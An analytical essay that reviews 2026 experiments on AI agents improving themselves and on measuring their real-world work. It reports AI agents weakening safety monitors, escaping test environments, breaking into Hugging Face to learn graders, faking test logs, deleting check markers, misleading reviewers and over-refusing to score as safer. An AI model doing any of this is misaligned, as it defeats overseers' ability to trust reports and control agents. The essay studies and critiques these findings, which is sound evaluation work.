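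Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested agents on a fixed list of tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. They graded the results by the standards they expect of people. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In an earlier, smaller attempt by their colleague Anson Ho, AI failed every task.

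The 65% is a partial score, so it doesn't show how many pieces of work Epoch AI would have accepted as finished. Still, it suggests that agents can do a good part of ordinary professional work when somebody else picks the tasks. If Epoch AI gives the same list to later models, the results will be better evidence of growth than OpenAI's changing mix of requests.

The evidence so far supports Naam's warning against treating a benchmark's time horizon as the length of job one can safely hand over. It supports much less strongly the claim that progress in real work is slow. ErnestScribbler found that METR's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. However, METR may have used more capable people to time the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested. Google's data cover only one period, so they can't show a trend. OpenAI's data cover several months, but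 an unknown part of the change comes from its staff.

### Unwanted actions

Agents working unattended have also done things nobody asked them to do. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. On 20 October the company described two internal coding agents that had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour. EconoTimes reported that California's lawsuit against OpenAI refers to at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped testing environments.

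These counts can't show how often agents misbehave. OpenAI published its cases without saying how many runs had no problems, and California may count incidents differently. A company can also report only what its monitoring catches, and an agent that weakens a safeguard may keep its own behaviour out of the record. The published cases show that such behaviour happens outside deliberately artificial tests. In July, OpenAI's agents compromised the company's own research infrastructure, which led to the shutdown of its training service.

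That month, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation also broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them, rather than to get the answers. METR inferred this from the agents' recorded reasoning and behaviour, and the finding covers only one evaluation. Knowing the scoring rules can be enough for an agent to find a grader shortcut, even without the answers.

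If an agent can influence how it is tested, its score depends partly on whether it does so. This is a particular problem for claims of self-improvement. Suppose an agent discovers that a grader checks only the totals in a spreadsheet, and saves that fact in its notes. Its score on new spreadsheets will rise while the rest of its work stays the same or gets worse. Held-out tasks won't reveal the shortcut if the same grader marks them. Comparing the agent with a frozen copy won't reveal it either, because the copy lacks the note and will score lower, making the shortcut look like a real improvement.

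The experimenter can reduce the risk by keeping the grader, its settings and the logs on a machine the agent can't reach. A second grader that checks different parts of the work also helps, as long as the agent never receives its scores. If the improvement appears only under the first grader, the agent has probably learned about the grader instead of the task.

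## Demonstrations of agents improving themselves

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove mathematically that the rewrite would increase its expected reward. Ren and colleagues treat this design as the theoretical upper limit for self-improvement. Useful programs are too complicated for such proofs, so recent systems test changes instead. The agent changes its code, the new version attempts some tasks, and the system keeps the change if the results are good enough. However, a change can pass through luck or by exploiting a flaw in how the tasks are graded.

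### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*The Darwin Gödel Machine* (May 2025) describes the best-known system of this kind, a coding agent that rewrites its own code to do better on programming tasks. Sakana AI built it with Jeff Clune's lab at the University of British Columbia. Its search for better versions works a little like evolution, with an archive of agents that starts from one simple ancestor. Each iteration has four steps.

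1. The system picks a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores have better odds, but the others also have a chance.
2. The parent edits a copy of its own code to fix a weakness that appeared in its earlier attempts.
3. The edited copy attempts a set of programming tasks.
4. If the copy can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

Because of the last step, a change that doesn't help at first can lead to a better one later. Only the harness changes, not the model's weights.

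Over 80 iterations, the best score on the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%. The changes included better tools for viewing and editing files, and a step that generates several solutions and picks one. Some of the increase is probably luck, because the same benchmark guided the search and measured the final score. But luck can't explain most of it, since if 80 identical agents each attempted 200 tasks with a 50% chance of passing each, the top score would beat the average by only about 9 percentage points.

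The researchers also ran two controls, both of which did worse than the full system. In one, the original agent wrote every edit, so later agents could become better programmers but never modified agents themselves. The other had no archive, and each new version had to build on the latest one.

In the fixed-improver control, the original agent made the edits. The control's lower score is some evidence of recursion, since it suggests that agents that had become better at programming also made better edits. However, a search like this depends heavily on chance, so a convincing comparison would need several full runs of each version.

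Sakana AI also reported that some agents claimed to have run software tests when they hadn't, and wrote fake logs of the results. In a separate experiment, the researchers asked the system to fix this problem and scored it with a check that looked for certain markers in the logs. One version got a perfect score without fixing the problem, by removing the code that wrote the markers. The researchers could trace this because the archive preserved every version's code and ancestry.

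### Eight days of rewriting a research agent

The Darwin Gödel Machine measures programming skill, on the assumption that a better programmer is also better at improving agents. Weco AI, a company that builds research agents, tested its agents on research work instead. Its system, AIDE², rewrites an agent that revises working code to raise a measurable score, for example by training a more accurate model. According to Noqta (2026), Weco announced the results on 14 July 2026 as the first experimental evidence that recursive self-improvement works.

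*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an outer agent that rewrites the code of an inner agent, which does the research tasks.

1. The outer agent reads the earlier versions of the inner agent and their grades, then rewrites the best version so far.
2. The new version works on a fixed set of tasks: training models, designing algorithms for puzzles with many possible solutions, and improving other agents' harnesses. Each task has a fixed budget in dollars, which covers both model calls and the cost of running code.
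3. While it works, the inner agent sees a public score. When the budget runs out, it hands in one solution.
4. The system scores that solution on private data that the inner agent never sees, and averages the private scores across tasks.
5. If the average beats the best so far, the new version becomes the one that the outer agent edits next.

With T tasks, the grade of an agent a is

g(a) = (1/T) × Σ rₜ(x̂ₜ)

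where x̂ₜ is the solution the agent handed in for task t and rₜ is its private score. Every version has the same budget, so an agent can't raise its grade by spending more. Private scoring also removes the reward for a solution that fits only the public data.

The outer agent proposed 99 rewrites in eight days, and the system accepted seven of them. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which its engineers had developed over two years, scored 0.749 on the same tasks. In two other complete runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites.

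The researchers also tested the agents on held-out tasks from four other benchmarks. The table shows average scores, plus or minus one standard error, and higher is better in every row.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | After step 47 | After step 85 | Human-tuned agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1,536 ± 33 | 1,713 ± 26 | 1,790 ± 9 | 1,511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench (machine learning contests, percentile) | 67.8 ± 0.6 | 73.0 ± 0.5 | 72.2 ± 1.1 | 70.8 ± 0.7 |
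| FML-Bench (research code, % improvement) | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
| WeatherBench 2 (forecasting skill gained) | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

The final agent clearly beats the starting agent on the first three benchmarks, and probably on the weather task, which has only three runs per agent. This is strong evidence that the system retained its gains, because the starting agent serves as a frozen control, the budgets are equal, and the tests include a subject the system never practised on.

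The final agent clearly beats the human-tuned agent only on ALE-Bench, where the human-tuned agent did no better than the simple starting agent. On MLE-Bench, the final agent's lead is about the size of the measurement error, and on FML-Bench the two agents tie. On the weather task, both rewritten agents found the same family of effective changes in all three runs, while the human-tuned agent found a comparable solution at most once. Three runs of one task are too few to tell how large that advantage is.

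Many of the accepted changes addressed familiar problems. The starting agent always built on its highest-scoring solution and included the whole history of its attempts in each request to the model. The final agent divides its effort among five strategies, such as cautious edits and aggressive rewrites, and periodically reworks its best solution under a different strategy. It also reads a short summary instead of the full history, which made its requests 7 to 50 times shorter and left more of the budget for attempts. The system found and tested these changes without an engineer, though an experienced one might well have made similar changes.

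Other additions had no effect. For example, the final agent has a rule meant to avoid choosing a solution that scored well by luck, but when the researchers replayed the rule on the outside benchmarks, they found it had never changed the agent's choice. They don't know which parts of the final agent produce its gains.

The final agent includes a patch that affects its own scoring. The private scoring script for one task crashed on every test case if any single case failed, and the patch prevents the crash. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired a broken evaluation instead of exploiting it. Still, such a repair can raise an agent's grade without making it a better researcher, and it shows that the agent's code could influence the software that graded it. The outside benchmarks are more trustworthy because a patch for one task's scoring script is unlikely to help there.

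The researchers also measured how often the agents used grader shortcuts when writing code for graphics processors. An agent could see how fast its code ran in isolation, and the researchers then checked whether the speed-up persisted when the code ran as part of a larger program. Across 38 cases, the starting agent used shortcuts in 55%, the final agent in 32%, and the human-tuned agent in 39%. The final and human-tuned agents differed by only about three cases. The drop from 55% to 32% is larger, but it may simply be because the final agent's instructions include a reminder that hidden data will decide its score.

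### Did the rewritten agent become a better improver?

Weco calls AIDE² recursive because each accepted rewrite becomes the starting point for the next. But the outer agent was the company's human-tuned agent for all eight days, so in Han and colleagues' terms, the procedure for making improvements stayed fixed and only the thing being improved changed.

In a separate experiment, the "ignition test", the researchers tested whether the procedure could also improve. They put the step-47 agent in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the human-tuned agent in the same job. Each had three runs of 50 steps, starting with the same inner agent to improve. The average final grades were 0.780 with the step-47 agent and 0.782 with the human-tuned one.

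The step-47 agent came close to its final grade after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-tuned agent. If that difference held up, a system that finds improvements in half the time could speed up its own development. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive because each agent had only three runs, and say a decisive test would cost too much. They conclude only that the step-47 agent showed no obvious loss of ability in the outer role.

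The test was demanding in one respect, because the opponent had taken two years to engineer. However, the researchers didn't run a comparison with the starting agent in the outer role, which would have shown whether the rewriting had made the agent any better at making improvements.

### A skill for writing skills

*Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) applies the same idea to skills. It gives an agent a "meta-skill", a written procedure for improving other skills. The meta-skill is itself a skill, so the agent can also improve it by following the same procedure.

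To improve an ordinary skill, the agent studies records of earlier attempts, works out what went wrong, and writes one or two new versions. The system tests each version. A separate reviewer that can't see the agent's reasoning rejects empty or unusable changes. The agent then chooses which version to build on and whether to continue. It may create up to four versions of each skill.

Each test of a new meta-skill is much larger than a test of an ordinary skill, because the agent has to use the meta-skill to improve several ordinary skills. The meta-skill's score is the average gain in those skills' scores. The agent can rewrite any part of the procedure, including the rules for review and selection, but it can't change the scoring.

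In the main experiment, the same model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, made the improvements and performed the tasks. The researchers used the original and refined meta-skills to develop skills for 83 tasks in eight fields, allowing each meta-skill up to four versions per skill.

| Source of the skills | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| No skill | 45.5% |
| SkillEvolver, an earlier automatic method | 54.5% |
| Original meta-skill | 55.9% |
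| Skills written by people | 56.4% |
| Refined meta-skill | 60.7% |

Self-improvement accounts for the 4.8-point difference between the original and refined meta-skills. Most of the gain over having no skill came from the original meta-skill, which the researchers wrote.

The 4.8-point gain is also less certain than it looks. Each version made five attempts at each of the 83 tasks, so the gain is 20 passes out of 415 attempts. The five attempts at a task share one skill, and one that happens to be good or bad can change all five results. The gain was uneven across fields. Pass rates rose by 24 points in mathematics, 22 in media and 11 in software engineering, but fell by 3 to 5 points in cybersecurity, science and industrial work. The nine media tasks account for about half of the total gain.

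The benchmark counts an attempt as a pass if it earns any reward above zero, which is more lenient than requiring full completion. A task about exporting a 3D scene also seems to appear both among the tasks used to refine the meta-skill and among the 83 test tasks. This overlap can't explain the whole difference, because one task can contribute at most 1.2 points.

Refining the meta-skill used about as many tokens as developing eleven ordinary skills, which adds less than 15% to the total for all 83. The original meta-skill didn't get these extra tokens. On a smaller set of tasks, raising the limit from one version per skill to eight increased the pass rate from 47.5% to 82.5%, so using more tokens can help considerably even with the same procedure.

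### Whether Skill∞ is recursive

Skill∞ comes closer to recursion than the eight-day AIDE² run, because the agent rewrote the procedure it was following and then used the new version. According to the records of each round, the agent had twice accepted a new version of a skill while working on the 3D scene, although the same error remained. It traced the problem to the meta-skill's rule for choosing between versions and added a requirement to check whether a change had made progress on the error it was meant to fix. The meta-skill's score rose from 0.55 to 0.83.

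In the next round, the agent followed its new rule and proposed keeping a record of intermediate scores and failures. This version tied with the previous one, but the agent kept it after checking that it had fixed the targeted problem in the 3D scene task. Two more versions brought no further improvement, and the process stopped.

Across the 83 tasks, the agent kept 54% of new versions that tied with their predecessor when using the refined meta-skill, compared with 83% when using the original. The rewriting had therefore changed how the agent made decisions, which rewording alone would probably not have done.

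On Han and colleagues' scale, the scores of 55.9% and 60.7% are the right kind of evidence for L3, because the old and new procedures were compared from the same starting point. If the difference holds up in repeated runs, Skill∞ will have completed one round of recursion. It has not demonstrated successive rounds, because the improved procedure did not measurably improve itself further.

In an interview with Der Spiegel (2026), Yang argues that today's systems fall short of genuine recursive self-improvement. One reason is that people still decide which part of the code the AI should improve. Another is that AI is not good enough at evaluating its own results, so an open-ended process may stop after the first loop. Skill∞ partly answers the first objection, since the agent itself found the weak rule in its procedure. The second still applies, because every score came from automatic checks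 supplied with the tasks, and Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only where such checks exist.

### A Claude model that trained a stronger one

The systems described so far changed notes or code but did not change the model's weights. In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which its model Claude Sonnet 5 devised training for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. This early version was somewhat stronger than Sonnet 5 and had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's usual safety training. The training Sonnet 5 devised was meant to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving users or agreeing with them when they are wrong.

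Sonnet 5 could create training data but not invent new training methods. It proposed a set of examples, and the system trained the early Opus 4.8 on them. Petri, an automated auditing tool, then tested the trained model in difficult simulated conversations, and Sonnet 5 used the results to plan its next attempt. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best used about 2,400 examples from simple templates and public datasets.

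Anthropic measures success by the share of the "safety gap" that training closes:

share closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

Sonnet 5's best solution closed 65% of the gap with far less data than developers normally use. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full safety training, closed 72%.

That comparison probably favours Sonnet 5. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), the full report on the project, explains that Sonnet 5 used the Petri audit as its target. Its 65% is the best of more than 50 attempts on the same kind of test that guided the search. Anthropic's usual training covers many more behaviours than these ten, and the researchers warn against applying the result to overall safety. They also didn't test whether the improvement would survive the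 extensive further training that a model normally receives.

The other experiments in the project had better controls. Agents based on Opus 4.8 developed training methods for small open models and worked on one kind of misbehaviour at a time. The agents could see their scores on three to five benchmarks, but the researchers kept another benchmark hidden. The highest-ranked method improved behaviour on the hidden benchmark for all ten kinds of misbehaviour. The selected methods also worked on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size of those the agents had trained.

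But longer searching didn't always improve behaviour. For deception, the researchers ran Petri audits, in which lower scores are better, on methods from different parts of the ranking. The untrained model scored 7.5, a method near the middle scored 5.4, and the winner scored 5.7. On prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is reading, a middle-ranked method achieved 6.2 of the winner's 6.6 points of improvement. Two kinds of misbehaviour are too few to establish a pattern, but in these cases much of the later progress on the visible benchmarks barely appeared on an independent test.

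The agents also beat 28 human safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each to propose a method. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, and the human proposals closed 20%. Chen and colleagues say this isn't a direct comparison, because the agents could test and revise about 150 methods while the people got no feedback on theirs.

### Cheating in the research runs

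A monitoring system searched 1,601 of the agents' research records for cheating and confirmed it in 39, or 2.4%. These records come from the experiments on small open models, so the rate doesn't cover Sonnet 5's work on Opus 4.8.

In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score through random variation. In 10, it wrote training examples that imitated a benchmark's format, and in 8 it tried to mislead the system that reviewed its proposals. Some cases belong to more than one group. Only one cheating attempt reached the top three in its ranking, and none was among the methods the researchers reported.

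The 2.4% figure is a minimum because the monitor relied partly on agents stating their intentions in their written reasoning, and Anthropic warns that future models may not do so. The most common form of cheating is reporting the best of several runs, which people also do, and a grader can't recognise it from the submitted work alone.

The agents ran into a different problem when they trained two larger open models against all ten kinds of misbehaviour at once. A model can look safer by refusing more requests, including harmless ones. On the smaller model, the highest-scoring method reached 48.0 but failed a check for unnecessary refusals that people had designed in advance. The best method that passed every check scored 21.6. Without the refusal check, the system would have rewarded a less useful model.

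### What people supplied

In Anthropic's experiments, the agents found literature, proposed methods, ran the training and interpreted the scores. People supplied most of what surrounded that work:

- the choice of ten kinds of misbehaviour and the definition of each
- benchmarks or an audit that could measure them, with checks that each benchmark worked
- the models to train, including an early Opus 4.8 that already had some relevant training
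- the computing power and the limits on time and training
- the harness, including the agents' shared record of results
- rules against copying a stronger model's answers or using test data, and a monitor to enforce them
- tests for lost abilities, unnecessary refusals and awareness of being tested
- the decision about which results were good enough.

Agents that chose their own research direction did about as well as agents given a human idea to start from. This suggests that, for well-defined problems with quick tests, people contribute more by defining and measuring the problem than by proposing solutions. The result may not extend to problems that appear only after days of agent work, because those would allow far fewer attempts.

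Digital Trends describes the outcome as one AI improving another "only in a limited way". Sonnet 5 did not change, and the experiment measured improvement in Opus 4.8's behaviour, not in its research skill. To test for recursive improvement, Anthropic would need to give the newly trained model the same research job and check whether it was better than Sonnet 5 at training a successor.

### A record in circle packing

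Also in August 2026, the technology company Cognizant announced a mathematical result from a coding agent based on Claude. The problem is to place 27 circles inside a square so that none overlap and the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Cognizant's *A Self-Improving AI Agent Just Broke a Math Record* (2026) reports a total of 2.685979, about 0.023% above the previous record of 2.685350, which had stood since 2011. Packomania, a website that keeps such records, has accepted the new result.

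Anyone with the coordinates can check the answer in a fraction of a second. If the square has sides of length 1, and circle i has its centre at (xᵢ, yᵢ) and radius rᵢ, every circle must satisfy

rᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 − rᵢ and rᵢ ≤ yᵢ ≤ 1 − rᵢ

and every pair of circles must satisfy

(xᵢ − xⱼ)² + (yᵢ − yⱼ)² ≥ (rᵢ + rⱼ)²

A short program can test all 351 pairs of the 27 circles and add up the radii, without any information about how the agent found the arrangement.

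The agent wrote a program to search for arrangements, then repeatedly tested it, recorded the result and revised it. It worked out that the best radii can be calculated exactly once the centres are fixed, because the distance between each pair of centres is then known and the rules become simple limits on sums of radii. The search therefore only has to try different positions for the centres. Cognizant ran six such loops, and the record came from the one allowed to rewrite its own improvement process as well as the search program.

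Cognizant's own follow-up is evidence that the ability to reach the record came from the model's first attempt at the search program, not from self-improvement. The team ran every version of the program 50 times from different starting positions. The first version, which cost $2.48 to produce, reached the record arrangement in about 10% of attempts, so running it 22 times would have given a 90% chance of finding the record with no further changes.

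After another $12 of self-improvement, the success rate rose from 10% to 14%. Cognizant concludes that the loop made a promising first attempt more reliable. But Cognizant ran each version only 50 times, so those rates are 5 and 7 successes. Two equally good programs would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about three times in ten. Cognizant would need roughly 1,000 runs of each version to reliably detect a difference between 10% and 14%.

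## Controlled re-tests on tasks the agent has not seen

Developers of self-improving agents often test them only once, on tasks much like the ones the agents practised on. Several research groups have since tested more strictly, using repeated runs, shuffled task orders or held-out tasks. Most of the gains shrank in these tests, and some turned into losses.

### Two methods of keeping notes

Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank both let an agent learn from experience without changing its weights. In Agent Workflow Memory, a model reviews each completed task and writes a workflow, a recipe of two to five steps that omits task-specific details. For example, the recipe for finding a software project's main contributor might be to open the project's page, click "Commits" and then click "Contributors". The system discards duplicates and shows the agent every saved workflow on all later tasks.

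ReasoningBank also learns from failures. After each task, a model writes up to three notes, each with a title, a one-sentence summary and a few sentences of advice. Before a new task, a search program gives the agent only the few most relevant notes. Neither method tests whether a note helps before saving it.

Researchers at the software company Salesforce re-tested both methods in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, August 2026). The agent started without notes and worked through each benchmark one task at a time, so every task was new when the agent reached it. The benchmarks were WebArena, with 812 tasks on shopping, map, forum and code-hosting sites; VisualWebArena, with 910 tasks that also involve images; and SCUBA, with 267 usable tasks in customer-management software. GPT-5-mini did the tasks and wrote the notes. The researchers ran each setup three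 times.

The test favoured the methods in one respect. The model that wrote the notes received the benchmark grader's pass-or-fail result for each task, whereas the original methods relied on an AI judge's estimate of whether the task had succeeded.

| Benchmark and task order | No notes | Agent Workflow Memory | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, usual order | 54.8% | 54.1% | 56.3% |
| WebArena, first shuffle | 54.8% | 49.1% | 49.8% |
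| WebArena, second shuffle | 54.8% | 49.8% | 50.7% |
| VisualWebArena, usual order | 54.9% | 54.5% | 55.6% |
| VisualWebArena, first shuffle | 54.9% | 52.4% | 56.0% |
| VisualWebArena, second shuffle | 54.9% | 52.9% | 56.4% |
| SCUBA, usual order | 29.7% | 28.0% | 31.1% |

In the usual order, ReasoningBank gained 1.5 points on WebArena, or about 12 tasks out of 812. This gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). If the notes made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 23% of the time. With six runs instead of three, the gain was 1.4 points and p fell to 0.07. A small benefit in this order is therefore plausible but not established.

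ReasoningBank had reported a much larger gain on 684 WebArena tasks, from 46.7% to 53.9% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ye and colleagues, whose agent scored 55.3% on those tasks without notes, suggest that notes help weak agents more than strong ones. That may be only part of the explanation. When they ran Gemini 2.5 Pro on all 812 tasks, it scored 49.0% without notes and 51.0% with them. Its score without notes was close to that of ReasoningBank's agent, but it gained less than a third as much.

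### More variation between runs

Notes also made the results less predictable. Across two methods and twelve groups of tasks, the standard deviation between runs rose in 17 of 24 cases, fell in five and stayed the same in two. On WebArena's code-hosting tasks, the best and worst runs differed by 4.4 points without notes and by 7.8 points with ReasoningBank. A chance event early in a run can have lasting effects because it changes the notes, which affect how the agent does later tasks and therefore what it writes next.

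Three runs give only a rough estimate of variation, and the increase doesn't hold for every model. On WebArena, ReasoningBank increased the variation in 7 of 12 cases with the open model GPT-OSS-120B and in 5 of 12 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is about what chance would produce. The runs still differed considerably for all three models, so a single run with notes is weak evidence of a gain of a few points.

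### The hidden order of the tasks

WebArena's tasks come in a fixed order, and the early ones tend to be easier. In two of the three sequences that Ye and colleagues plotted, the agent without notes began with a success rate of about 75% and fell below 40% after the first 150 tasks. An agent that keeps notes therefore starts with many successes to learn from. This advantage seems unintended, and the benchmark's creators may have just started with simple tasks.

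Shuffling the tasks turned ReasoningBank's gain of 1.5 points into an average loss of 4.5. Agent Workflow Memory lost slightly more. Task order doesn't affect the agent without notes because it does each task independently.

The effect varies with the model and the benchmark. In one shuffled order on WebArena, ReasoningBank scored 3.6 points lower with GPT-OSS-120B but only 1.0 lower with Gemini 2.5 Pro. On VisualWebArena, it scored slightly higher in both shuffled orders than in the usual one.

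Shuffling removes the easy start, but it may also separate similar tasks that were next to each other, where a fresh note would be most useful. Two shuffled orders can't show which change explains the results. The distinction matters little to a user, since real requests don't arrive sorted by difficulty or type.

### Notes that recommended impossible actions

Ye and colleagues read ReasoningBank's notes and found advice that the agent could not follow. Many notes recommended using an API, which lets programs exchange data directly, but the agent could only operate a browser. Others recommended asking the user for confirmation, but no user was available, so the agent could wait until its time ran out. The model that wrote the notes had no information about either restriction.

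The agent also saved lessons from answers that the grader passed by mistake. One task was to check whether a university in Pittsburgh was within an hour's drive of the airport. The map site failed to give a route, so the agent took the coordinates from the page's URL, calculated the straight-line distance with the haversine formula, and guessed the driving time. The grader only looked for the word "yes", so it passed the answer. The agent then saved a note describing the method as a reliable fallback. It used such notes more often the earlier they appeared in a run.

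In the opposite case, the agent correctly reported spending of "$0.00" for a certain day, but the grader required "0" and marked the answer wrong. The resulting note advised looking for purchases under other accounts. In an ordinary benchmark, a grading mistake affects one task, but here it can affect many later ones through the note.

The researchers then gave the note-writing model the grading criteria, reports of failed clicks, and a warning against impossible actions. This recovered 2.9 of the 5.0 points lost in the first shuffled order and 1.1 of the 4.1 lost in the second. The agent still did worse than it did without notes. Only part of this remedy is available in practice, because everyday requests rarely come with grading criteria.

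### Whether agents use the lessons they store

Comparing an agent's performance with and without notes can't show whether it acts on what the notes contain. To test this, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, altered the stored experience of four systems. Raw experience is a step-by-step record of an earlier success, and condensed experience is a general lesson drawn from such records. They emptied the records, shuffled their steps, or swapped them for records of unrelated tasks. They also corrupted the lessons or replaced them with meaningless symbols or irrelevant statements such as "Art expresses human creativity and emotion".

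Tampering with raw records usually made the agents perform much worse, so they were using those records. Tampering with condensed lessons mostly made little difference. This pattern held for large and small models.

ReasoningBank was the most informative case because it stores only condensed lessons. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on four groups of WebArena tasks, removing the lessons lowered the success rate in all four. Replacing their text with symbols barely lowered it, and sometimes raised it slightly. Having a block of text seems to have helped the agent more than the text's meaning did.

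This result suggests another control for claims of self-improvement, similar to a placebo in medicine. If an agent with notes beats one without them, the experimenter should also test an agent whose notes contain filler, because only outperforming that agent would show that the lessons in the notes helped.

Zhao and colleagues give three reasons why agents neglect lessons:

- Many lessons are vague or don't fit the task. In cases where an agent succeeded without lessons but failed with them, the lessons had distracted it from the goal, encouraged it to rely on outdated assumptions about a page, or led it to a premature conclusion.
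- Models give more weight to what has just happened in the current task. An analysis of which parts of the input influenced the output found that condensed lessons had little effect.
- Some tasks hardly require experience. On questions about general knowledge, neither kind of tampering changed the results much, probably because the models already knew enough to answer.

The haversine note shows that agents follow some lessons. A concrete instruction probably changes behaviour more than advice to be careful, whether or not the instruction is right.

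The Salesforce re-test offers some support for storing raw records. On SCUBA, it included a third method, Synapse, which shows the agent records of earlier attempts as examples. Synapse scored 33.2%, compared with 31.1% for ReasoningBank and 29.7% without notes. This evidence is limited because it comes from one benchmark, but it is consistent with the tampering results.

### Skills on held-out tasks

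Skills are usually more specific than ReasoningBank's notes, so agents may be more likely to follow them. In September 2026, Piao and colleagues tested whether skills help on new tasks of the same kind. They compared five methods that revise a skill over up to 20 rounds of practice and one that writes a skill only once. Every method used the same model, agent and tasks, on six benchmarks that included spreadsheets, software repairs and health questions. Each method had to choose its final skill before the test tasks were unlocked.

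Of the 36 results, 21 showed improvement on the practice tasks. Five of those 21 kept the whole gain on the test tasks, 13 kept part of it, and three kept none. In ten of the 36 results, the agent scored lower on the test tasks with the skill than without it.

The researchers define retention as the gain on test tasks minus the gain on practice tasks, and it ranged from +3.4 to −15.0 points. Both gains are relative to the agent without a skill, which matters because the test tasks may be harder. On the spreadsheet benchmark, that agent scored 15 points lower on the test tasks than on the practice tasks.

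These numbers are rough because the test sets have only 17 to 40 tasks. A single task can change a score by 2.5 to 5.9 points and determine whether a skill counts as keeping all or part of its gain. Some skills also did well on the practice tasks through luck, and their scores would fall on new tasks even if the skills were perfectly general. The text of the skills also provides evidence of real overfitting, meaning that a skill fits its practice tasks too closely. For example, one spreadsheet skill prescribed particular column names and an output file for every task.

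An AI judge that read pairs of finished skills ranked them in the same order as their test scores in 108 of 126 pairs. But its predictions about single edits were only weakly related to the results on spreadsheet tasks and unrelated to those on biomedical tasks. A developer therefore has to run an edited skill to find out whether the edit helps.

Piao and colleagues' own method keeps only a guide to writing skills and writes a new skill for each task, an idea similar to the meta-skill in Skill∞. It scored highest on all six benchmarks, by 4.3 to 22.5 points. However, it could check its work and retry once on each test task, which the other methods could not. The experiment doesn't show how much of the lead came from that extra attempt.

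### A frozen control on 40 tasks

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Trace Evolution Bench*, measured how much test scores vary when the agent stays the same. Their main test has 40 held-out coding tasks. In each of three trials, an unchanged agent based on the model DeepSeek v4 Pro took the test four times. Its best and worst scores differed by 7.5, 5.0 and 12.5 points in the three trials.

They then tried three methods of updating the agent's instructions or notes, with three trials each. They subtracted the frozen agent's change over the same trial from each gain, and seven of the nine adjusted gains were larger than the frozen agent's range.

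Much of that success comes from the subtraction. The frozen agent's score fell in all three trials, so subtracting its change raised every method's result. In one trial, a method gained 7.5 points while the frozen agent lost 7.5, which counted as an advantage of 15. This adjustment is fair if the test conditions had become worse for both agents, but it overstates the method's gain if the frozen agent was merely unlucky. Without the subtraction, only three of the nine gains exceed the frozen agent's range.

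The pattern also did not appear with two other models, GLM and MiniMax. Only three of their 15 comparable runs scored above the frozen agent's range, and no method did so in every trial with all three models.

### Self-written and human-written skills

*MUSE-Autoskill* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper by ByteDance researchers, compared skills written by an agent with skills written by people. On 75 tasks, the researchers' own agent, using GPT-5.5, scored 47.0% without skills, 53.4% with skills it had written and 59.7% with human-written ones, so its own skills provided about half the benefit of the human-written ones. The gap between the two was larger on a second benchmark, SkillLearnBench, where the agent scored 48.0% with its own skills and 72.0% with human-written ones.

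Lin and colleagues emphasise a more favourable result. On the tasks that the agent's own skills successfully covered, it scored 85.2% with those skills and 81.2% with human-written ones. These tasks were probably easier than average, since the agent scored much higher on them with human-written skills than it did on the full set with the same skills. The self-written skills fell short mainly because they left other tasks uncovered.

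The agent writes skills while it works, so some of its advantage on the covered tasks may come from having practised on them. This makes the comparison weaker evidence about new tasks than Piao and colleagues' test. The ranking is also unsettled, because the refined self-written skills did better in the Skill∞ experiment, which used a different model and different tasks.

### Models that built and revised their own harness

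Lehmann and Vahdati gave models the larger job of building a complete harness for the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 and then improving it.

1. The model receives a nearly empty code folder, the rules for connecting to the games, and a general-purpose coding tool. It writes a program that plays the games by calling the same model.
2. The program plays five development games.
3. The model receives the program's code, scores, costs and records of play, and revises the program. It plays the same five games again, and the model revises it a second time.
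4. All three versions also play 20 held-out games, whose results the model never sees.

The study covered seven models, two of them at two levels of reasoning effort. Each of the nine combinations built a harness three times from scratch, giving 27 independent lines of development. Nobody edited the code or gave advice between stages. The model calls cost at least $18,000.

The first versions scored about the same on both sets of games, averaging 26.1 on the development games and 24.5 on the held-out games. After two revisions, the development score had risen by 8.42 points and the held-out score by 2.80. The 95% interval for the held-out gain runs from −1.44 to 7.35, so on the held-out games the revisions may have helped considerably, done nothing, or done slight harm.

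Lehmann and Vahdati call the difference between the two gains the adaptation gap. If D₀ and D₂ are the development scores before and after the revisions, and T₀ and T₂ are the held-out scores, then

G = (D₂ − D₀) − (T₂ − T₀) = 8.42 − 2.80 = 5.62

This gap is Piao and colleagues' retention measure with the sign reversed. Its interval, from 1.78 to 9.77, excludes zero, which is good evidence that results on the development games overstated the improvement. Only about a third of the gain carried over to tasks the agent had not seen.

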